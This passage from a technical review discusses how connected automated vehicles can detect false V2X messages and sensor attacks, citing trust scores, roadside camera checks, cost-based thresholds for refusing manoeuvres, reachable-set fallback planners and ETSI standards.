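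With only one honest car and one malicious car, comparing their free space was often inconclusive in this scenario because neither car could be assumed to be right. A single honest car was enough to counter the falsely reported vehicle only because the method penalises any car that reports a vehicle in another car's free space. If an attacker falsely reported free space where a real vehicle stood, the same rule would penalise the honest car that had detected the vehicle. Redmill and Srinivasan exclude such attacks and estimate that detecting them would require at least two honest cars with overlapping views.

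A trust score needs a history, and on a motorway B often negotiates with a stranger. Su and colleagues handle newcomers by multiplying in a factor that grows with the number n of status messages received,

ρ^(λ/n),

and taking the square root of its product with a measure of how fresh the messages are. With their example values of 0.5 for ρ and 5 for λ, the factor is 0.03 after one message, 0.5 after five and 0.84 after twenty. An attacker who takes a new identity starts again from the bottom, but so does an honest car that changes its pseudonym for privacy. A patient attacker can also build up the factor for a ghost vehicle just by sending messages.

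In *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a central authority keeps the scores. A car compares the perception data it receives with its own sensor data and sends the authority a vote over the internet for or against the sender. It does not vote if it cannot see the place concerned. The authority knows the real identity behind each pseudonym, so one car cannot vote several times under different names.

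Limits on voting make collusion harder. A car can vote on any given car only once in a set period, and it can vote against only one car in another set period. The authority bans a car after votes against it in two separate time windows. In simulations of two cities, the system let through about 230 times fewer bad messages than the alternatives but blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones.

Asavisanu and colleagues designed the votes for shared perception, where another car can often see whether a report is true. Cars could vote on a manoeuvre only after its outcome, and even then an abandoned lane change would not prove that the plan was false, because honest cars often abandon them too. B can learn from A's reputation that A's past messages were mostly true, but cannot use it to confirm the plan A has just sent.

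### Roadside cameras

A roadside unit can serve as a third source that is neither in B nor under A's control. The detection algorithm by Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026), which the Modena group developed in its FuSeCar project, runs on traffic lights with cameras:

1. The unit receives a status message and discards it if the claimed position is outside its coverage area.
2. It calculates the positions of the vehicles that its cameras have detected.
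3. It looks for a vehicle within two metres of the claimed position. One metre of this tolerance allows for the sensors and the other for satellite positioning.
4. If it finds none, it raises an alarm.

The simulation included 536 vehicles, of which 27 attacked. With all 43 traffic lights in use, the best median F1 score was 0.941, and there were no false alarms with any number of lights. The comparison system, F2MD, relies on cars that check the content of messages. Its precision fell from slightly over 0.4 when a tenth of the cars took part to about 0.23 when all of them did. Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues attribute the drop to overlapping reports, which increased the number of false alarms.

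Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues fully trust the roadside units because public authorities usually run them, and they include no protection against a compromised unit. If that trust is justified, one unit can settle a dispute about A's position without a vote. But an attacker who took over the unit could discredit every honest car in its area.

The algorithm checks positions, so for a manoeuvre B could use it only to confirm whether A is at its reported position. It could later help establish whether A made the lane change, if the road has such units.

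### Using messages to check the sensors

A vehicle can also use messages to check its own sensors. Qualcomm's patent *Sensor misbehavior detection system utilizing communications* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that detects an object with its sensors, receives a message about the same object and compares the two to detect malicious behaviour. If B's lidar shows a truck ahead of A that several other cars do not report, the mismatch could reveal a laser attack on B. The abstract does not explain how the device decides that the sensor is at fault and not the message.

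The methods that test messages all settle that question in advance, by treating some source as correct.

| Method | Source it treats as correct | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, camera check | The receiving car's front camera | An attack on the camera |
| Redmill and Srinivasan | The receiving car's own perception | An attack on its lidar |
| Su and colleagues | The receiving car's sensors and all misbehaviour reports | A sensor attack or forged reports |
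| Asavisanu and colleagues | The central authority | A compromised authority |
| Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues | The roadside units | A compromised unit |

Asavisanu and colleagues also leave attacks on sensors out of their study, although the votes come from the cars' own sensors.

When B's lidar and A's message disagree, B cannot use each to check the other. Suppose the lidar shows no truck and the message reports one. B would judge the message false if it trusted the lidar, and the lidar faulty if it trusted the message. Applying both rules would make B reject both sources, and applying whichever rule comes first would make the result depend on their order in the software.

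Repeated use can be worse, because if B's lidar is faulty, B will lower its trust in each car that contradicts the lidar and eventually exclude them all. The remaining senders then agree with the lidar, so the check on the lidar finds nothing wrong. If exclusion is permanent, as in Redmill and Srinivasan's method, B could not recover even after its lidar was repaired, unless it also reset the trust scores.

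B needs separate evidence for each check if it is to safely use messages to check its radar and its radar to check messages. It could first check its radar against messages from vehicles whose positions its camera has confirmed, and only then use the radar to judge A.

B can also compare disagreements across several neighbours. If only A's reported position differs from B's measurements, A is probably wrong. If four neighbours all appear two metres too far to the left, an error in B's own position is more likely. If honest senders were independently that far off 1% of the time, all four would be off at once in one of every 100 million cases. But tall buildings can disturb satellite reception for all four cars, and a Sybil attacker could invent all four. B would therefore count only senders that its sensors had matched to real vehicles.

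B can also test its sensors without any message. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* mentions watermarking, in which a system adds its own signal to its control commands and checks that the measurements respond. B could steer ten centimetres to one side within its lane, and real objects should then shift by the same distance in its sensor data. A replayed recording would not shift this way, though a spoofing device that tracked B's movement might compensate. B cannot use this test to check whether A's plan is true.

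### Better perception and forecasts

A more robust planning stack makes B's side of the comparison more reliable. Redmill and Srinivasan merge detections from several cars by giving more weight to those with a smaller estimated error and discarding the most uncertain ones. On V2V4Real, a dataset recorded with real cars, this improved average precision over the standard merging method by 27.4% when a detected box had to overlap the true one by half, and by 48.6% when the required overlap was 70%.

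They also corrected the error estimates. This reduced the average error in the estimated uncertainty of a car's length from 53% to 26%. For position, the error fell from 47% to 34% along one horizontal axis but stayed at about 34% along the other. The estimates for height became slightly worse. The estimated uncertainty of a car's heading remained poor, partly because lidar data can make the front of a car hard to tell from its back.

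These estimates matter for a planner check because B divides the difference between plan and forecast by the forecast's standard deviation. If B underestimates that standard deviation by a third, the squared distance d² becomes 2.25 times its true value. An honest plan with a true d² of 4.8 would then score 10.8 and exceed the threshold of 9.21.

Better error estimates protect mainly against noise. An attacker who copies a real truck into the lidar data may well produce a detection with a small estimated error, which the filter would keep. The defence by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, described in the previous section, targets deliberate changes and caught between about half and 84% of them.

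The earlier formula for the value of agreement gives a rough idea of what such a defence adds. At the same illustrative rates, if a matching attack on the planner accompanies a fifth of false plans, agreement multiplies the odds that a plan is true by 4. If B caught half of the matching attacks and disregarded the comparison in those cases, the factor would rise to 6.8. If it caught 84%, the factor would be about 13. Without any such attacks, the factor is 19. The calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that attackers do not adapt to the defence.

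## What should a vehicle do when the message and its planner disagree?

In the simulated lane changes, A gives up after half a second or a second without an answer. B therefore has to respond before it can find out whether A's message or its own planner is wrong. The best response depends on how likely the message is to be false and how serious each mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

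Let p be the probability that A's plan is false, given everything B knows, including the mismatch. C_false is the cost of accepting a false plan, and C_refuse is the cost of refusing an honest one. On average, accepting costs p × C_false and refusing costs (1 − p) × C_refuse. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p < C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_false).

If accepting a false plan does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing needlessly, B should refuse when the probability that the message is false exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm raised that probability to about 0.9%, so B should refuse even though over 99% of the alarms are false.

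The table applies these costs to the million messages of that example, 100 of them false.

| Policy | Honest plans refused | False plans accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Refuse everything | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 |
| Refuse after an alarm | 9,999 | 5 | 14,999 |

At these rates, B should refuse after an alarm only if accepting a false plan is more than about 105 times as bad as a needless refusal. If it is more than about 200,000 times as bad, B should refuse even without an alarm.

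Many lane-change requests are probably below the lower limit. If B brakes gently for a car that never comes, it loses a few metres, and if it wrongly refuses, A spends longer behind the truck. The two errors are about equally bad, so the threshold is near 50% and B should grant almost any request that its planner finds safe. In the head-on scenario by Bapp and colleagues, a false promise can kill people, while refusing risks only a low-speed collision with the lost load. An attacker would also prefer that kind of manoeuvre, so p is probably higher there. A single threshold would be too strict for lane changes or too lax for the head-on scenario.

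A refusal delays A, while much of the harm from a false plan falls on B. A manufacturer that considered only its own customers would therefore set C_refuse close to zero and refuse nearly everything. B could use ETSI's cooperation costs to judge how much A stands to lose, but A calculates them itself, and a dishonest A would exaggerate them.

### Warnings

When A warns of a hazard, ignoring a true message is instead the worse mistake. In the earlier example, A announces a swerve to avoid a stationary car that B's sensors have missed. If B ignores a true warning, it may crash, but if it believes a false one, it only slows down unnecessarily. If ignoring a true warning is 1,000 times as harmful as believing a false one, the threshold is 99.9%, so B should react even if it is 99% sure that the warning is false.

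Believing a false warning does little harm only if the reaction is mild, such as easing off and looking for the obstacle. Emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, so B needs much better evidence before it brakes hard. A mild reaction also limits what an attacker can gain by sending repeated false warnings.

### Refusing, waiting and accepting with care

B has more options than yes and no.

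| Response | If the plan is honest | If the plan is false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A waits, and the negotiation ends for everyone | No harm |
| Ask again | A loses up to a second | The same false plan comes back |
| Wait for evidence | A may give up | B may see that the sender does not move as announced |
| Accept with wider margins | B brakes earlier or harder | Less harm than full acceptance |
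| Abort after accepting | Harmless early, dangerous late | B limits its loss |
| Stop cooperating | B loses the benefit of every honest plan | B is safe from further false plans |

Asking A again helps if the message was out of date or B's sensors briefly lost track of A. It does not help B judge whether A is honest, because a repeated request has the same content. Waiting to see what A does suits announcements, which do not ask B for anything, but when A requests a gap, B usually has nothing to observe until it has opened the gap.

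A counter-proposal may be more useful than either. In one form of negotiation in ETSI's manoeuvre study, the receiver can choose between alternatives or propose its own. B could offer A the space behind B, so B would not have to brake. Accepting would delay A by a few seconds if it is really trying to pass the truck, but would gain it nothing if the request was meant to make B brake.

A wider margin requires harder braking. In the earlier example, B started 40 metres behind A and braked at 0.83 m/s² to keep a gap of 25 metres. Keeping 30 metres would require braking at 1.25 m/s², and keeping 35 metres would require 2.5 m/s². The margin protects B if A is slower than it reported or brakes after moving over.

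B can also accept, begin to brake gently and cancel if the evidence against A grows. This works well in the first few seconds, when B has fallen back only a little and A is still in its own lane.

### Backing out in the middle of a manoeuvre

Once A is crossing into the middle lane, a mistaken alarm could harm it more than any other car. Suppose A starts to cross at 120 km/h, 30 metres behind the truck, which is travelling at 80 km/h. To return to its lane, A would have to slow to the truck's speed before reaching it.

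| Time since A began to cross | Distance to the truck | Braking needed to return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 30 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 1 second | 19 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 8 m | 7.9 m/s² |

After two seconds, A would need something close to emergency braking, so refusing could cause a crash instead of a short delay. If that crash would be as bad as the one A risks by carrying on, the threshold rises to 50%, and an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time does not justify turning back.

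A should therefore finish its strict checks before it crosses the line. After that, A should give little weight to a mismatch between B's plan and its own forecast, and respond mainly to what its sensors measure, such as B closing the gap. Otherwise an attacker could wait until A is halfway across and then trigger an alarm.

An abort can also go wrong if only one car knows about it. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone, 2014) describes how lost or late messages can leave cars on conflicting trajectories. Its protocol lets all participants switch to a fallback and limits how long they can disagree to a constant on the order of milliseconds. The protocol covers only lost and delayed messages, so an insider could still confirm the switch and then not carry it out.

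### Switching cooperation off from outside

If a vehicle cautiously refuses to cooperate whenever a message and its planner disagree, an attacker who can cause such disagreements can stop vehicles from cooperating without getting any of them to accept a false plan.

Under J3186, one refusal ends the negotiation. If each checking car wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests, wrong refusals end about 3% of negotiations with three checking cars and about 10% of those with ten. If the attacker causes a mismatch in one car half the time, half of that car's negotiations fail. The attacker could do this with false perception data or a patterned car at the roadside, as described earlier. An insider could more easily join negotiations and refuse, but every refusal would carry its own certificate. If it provokes mismatches instead, the honest cars appear to be at fault.

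The damage depends largely on how long B's distrust lasts and whom it covers. Suppose B stops cooperating with everyone for ten minutes after each alarm. At the earlier rate of about one false alarm every 13 hours, B loses just over 1% of its cooperation time. But an attacker could broadcast one absurd request every ten minutes and keep every car in range from cooperating.

B would do better to refuse only that manoeuvre and be wary of the sender for a limited time. But mismatches with several neighbours that B's own sensors have confirmed suggest that B's planner is wrong. In that case B cannot judge whether a manoeuvre is safe, so it should decline all requests until its forecasts match its neighbours' movements again.

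An attacker could also block cooperation by exploiting the example rules for sharing gaps in ETSI's study. In one example, when two cars want the same gap, the first to send its intention gets it. In another, the receiver favours the car for which the manoeuvre makes the greater difference in cost. The attacker could send its request early, report a large difference in cost and leave the gap unused.

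In the ramp-merging and SafeCoop simulations, cars under attack did worse than cars that did not cooperate. A car facing persistent attacks may therefore be better off if it stops cooperating, although the attacker has then achieved its aim. In ETSI's study, a roadside station can suggest another strategy when a vehicle declines the first, and a car could similarly ask the next vehicle behind.

### A fallback that is safe whatever the sender does

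B can avoid much of the problem by never relying on A's promise for its safety. Planners of this kind use reachable sets, which contain every position another vehicle could occupy at a given moment. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the cycle:

1. The car plans the trajectory it would like to drive.
2. It takes only the first short piece and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
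3. It checks the combined trajectory against the reachable sets of all other vehicles.
4. If there is no overlap, it drives the first piece and starts again.
5. If there is an overlap, it shifts its intended acceleration towards the fail-safe manoeuvre until the check succeeds. In the worst case, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle.

A car that starts with a safe manoeuvre therefore always has one. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) gives two conditions for this guarantee: the car must start in a safe state, and the reachable sets must be exact or too large.

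B could use A's plan in step 1 to choose a trajectory that suits both cars, but must leave it out of step 3. A false plan could then make B drive inefficiently but could not remove its fallback. *SanDRA* (2025) makes a similar division for cars whose driving decisions come from a language model, which a planner also should not trust blindly. It accounts for interaction using the most likely movement of other vehicles, and ensures safety using reachable sets. On a motorway, its fallback can end by handing control to a cruise controller that is proved to keep a safe distance.

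In the head-on scenario, the oncoming car could still be in its own lane, so its reachable set would cover that lane until it had moved aside. Even if that car had promised to move, the automated car would not swerve until its sensors showed a clear path, and by then it might have lost the benefit of cooperating.

"Whatever the sender does" usually means whatever the sender might do while obeying the traffic rules. Traffic rules limit the sets in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) rules out lane changes by vehicles that are too slow or too close to a car in the new lane, and assumes that a vehicle behind will not run into the one ahead. In *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017), the assumption depends on priority. A car that must give way has to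 rule out a collision whatever others do, while a car with the right of way has to do so only for the case where others follow the rules. These planners protect B well against a sender who lies by radio but drives legally, and less well against one who is willing to cut in dangerously.

### What a fallback costs

Reachable sets grow quickly. If A can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s², the stretch of road where it might be is 6 metres long after one second, 24 metres after two and 54 metres after three. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) calls this spread unrealistic over long periods and notes that planners based on it become too conservative. A shorter planning horizon keeps the sets small but makes the planner brittle.

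B also pays in following distance. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s, A may brake at 8 m/s² without warning, and B reacts after half a second. The gap B needs is

g = 0.5v + v²/(2b) − v²/(2 × 8),

where v is the speed and b is the braking in B's fallback.

| Braking in B's fallback | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| 6 m/s² | 25.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 51.6 m |

In the denser traffic simulated by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, with 25 vehicles per kilometre per lane, the average gap is about 35 metres. That is too short for a car that limits its fallback braking to a comfortable 4 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* describes the choice of fail-safe manoeuvre as a trade-off between its comfort and the probability of having to use it.

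A planner can reduce how often it needs the fallback. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) contrasts fail-safe planning, which chooses the best trajectory and then calculates an emergency manoeuvre, with planners that adjust the trajectory to keep an emergency manoeuvre possible. For a lane change, A might drop back a little before asking, so that it could still return behind the truck if B closed the gap.

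Computing time need not be an obstacle. In *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024), networked vehicles calculate reachable sets in advance, so while driving they only shift and rotate the sets to the current position. They also use the sets to work out which vehicles need to consider each other.

None of this helps if B's sensors have missed a car, because the planner then has no reachable set for it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) sets a limit on perception error and keeps a fallback that works for any error within it. A tight limit makes the vehicle trigger the fallback more readily, while a wide one makes it leave more room in normal driving. An attack that hides an entire car would probably exceed any practical limit.

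Late messages need less drastic treatment than contradictory ones. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, one controller calculates the delay from the timestamp and skips ahead by that amount in the last plan it received. The car can keep following without new messages for as long as that plan remains accurate. If the plan was false, this method only prolongs the error.

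### Planning with uncertain positions

Redmill and Srinivasan, whose trust scores the previous section described, also built a planner that keeps more distance from vehicles whose position is uncertain. It uses model predictive control, which recalculates the best trajectory many times a second and carries out only its first step. The extra clearance is roughly

m = z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the other vehicle's position in the direction of the car, and z depends on the accepted risk of collision. At a risk of 0.1%, z is 3.09, so a σ of half a metre adds about 1.5 metres.

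The planner allows a total risk of 10% over a horizon of two or three seconds and divides it among the relevant vehicles and time steps. The 10% is a limit used in the calculation, not the car's actual crash rate. The planner adds a margin only where the two predicted paths come within three car lengths, about 14 metres, because margins everywhere would push the car off its route too early. If the planner finds no acceptable trajectory, the car slows down along its current path, stopping if necessary.

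In one simulation, the car turned left at a T-junction while an oncoming car strayed up to 0.6 metres towards it. The planner found a solution in 98.25% of time steps, compared with 98.40% when the oncoming car behaved normally. The turning car's greatest deviation from its intended path grew from 3.28 to 3.69 metres. When the oncoming car strayed further than 0.6 metres, the planner failed more often because the edge of the road left the turning car no room.

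After a mismatch, B could use such a planner to accept the message with a wider margin instead of refusing it. If B doubled its σ for A from half a metre to one metre, the clearance would grow from 1.5 to 3.1 metres. B should set σ itself, because an attacker can report a false position with a very small uncertainty.

The simulations do not show how the planner handles a false message. The car that strayed had no radio, and when Redmill and Srinivasan tested a falsely reported vehicle, the trust score excluded the sender before the car reached the junction. Without the trust score, the planner would presumably have steered around the false vehicle. The planner also assumes that the car knows its own position perfectly, and it predicts only one future for each neighbour.

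### Controllers that react less to false data

In cooperative adaptive cruise control, a car follows the one ahead closely by using the acceleration that the leading car sends by radio. The fallback, ordinary adaptive cruise control, needs a longer gap. At 25 m/s, a gap of half a second plus three metres is 15.5 metres, and one second plus three metres is 28 metres.

Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving*, looked for a way to keep the short gap without having to detect attacks. Their controller has an internal variable ρ, and they replaced it with

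ρ̄ = αρ + βy,

where y contains the six values the car measures or receives, and α and β are numbers that the designer chooses. With honest data, every choice gives exactly the same driving behaviour. With false data, the choices differ, because each uses the six values in a different combination. The researchers calculated how far an attacker with limited false values could push the car in each version and chose the one with the smallest range.

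The improvement does not worsen normal driving, but it holds only across the range as a whole, not for every attack. In a simulation with a falsified acceleration reading, the original controller reacted least. The researchers chose the limit on the false values arbitrarily, so the method reduces the effect of small false values but is not guaranteed to work against large ones.

A successor, *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2025), does use a form of detection. It runs four versions of the controller at once. Two use the acceleration of the car ahead, and two use the acceleration that car's controller has asked for. All four should give the same command. If one differs, the car follows the others, and it resets the faulty version once the attack stops or moves to another value. In simulation, the car always had a sound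 command available, even when the attacker switched targets instantly.

The method assumes that only one value is false at a time and needs three independent measurements of distance and speed. An insider in the car ahead can easily break this assumption by falsifying both kinds of acceleration it sends. *Improving Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Robustness to Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same change of variables to a different problem, in which vehicles' characteristics don't match the designer's model.

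All these controllers use a steady stream of numbers, which the car can weigh against each other many times a second. A commitment to change lanes in four seconds provides no such stream, so the fallback trajectory is the more promising method for lane changes.

### What the standards require

Under ETSI's manoeuvre study, the receiving vehicle decides whether to accept a shared plan and should report misbehaviour to both its manoeuvre partners and the security system. According to the study, redundancy can deal with technical failures, but cyberattacks need other solutions that engineers have yet to develop.

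ETSI's reporting standard, TS 103 759, leaves the vehicle's reaction to the manufacturer, so two cars may react differently to the same mismatch, and A cannot know in advance what to expect. The standard also has no message for warning partners. False warnings could become another way to block cooperation, so a cautious design would let a warning end the current manoeuvre but have no lasting effect on the accused car.

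Reporting to the misbehaviour authority can protect other cars later, but it does not help B decide, because reports are not sent in real time. A vehicle sends its report when it has a connection, which may be at a charging station, over the owner's Wi-Fi or in a service garage, and does not wait for an answer.

B could attach its forecast to a report, since the format allows new kinds of evidence. But the standard requires evidence that the authority can verify independently, and the authority could not verify a forecast that way. The standard does accept sensor readings, which the authority cannot fully verify either, but those record where a car was. An honest plan can differ from a good forecast, so even a forecast that the authority trusted would not prove misbehaviour.

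B could instead use the planner check to decide which messages to keep, and report only contradictions between signed messages. If A promised to stay between 22 and 25 m/s and its status messages then gave 30 m/s, the authority could see the contradiction without a planner. If an attacker invited two cars into the same gap, each car could report the request it received, and the authority could compare them. Both cases would need the manoeuvre detectors that the standard still lacks.

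The privacy rules make repeated offences harder to prove, because the authority must not be able to use reports to link a vehicle's short-term certificates to its long-term identity. To count A's abandoned lane changes across several certificates, the authority would need another part of the certificate system to make the link.

Refusing a manoeuvre and reporting its sender also need different thresholds. If only 0.9% of alarms involve a false message, B may still be right to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, but if it reported the sender after every alarm, about 99 of every 100 reports would accuse an honest car. The standard lets each manufacturer decide which observations to report.
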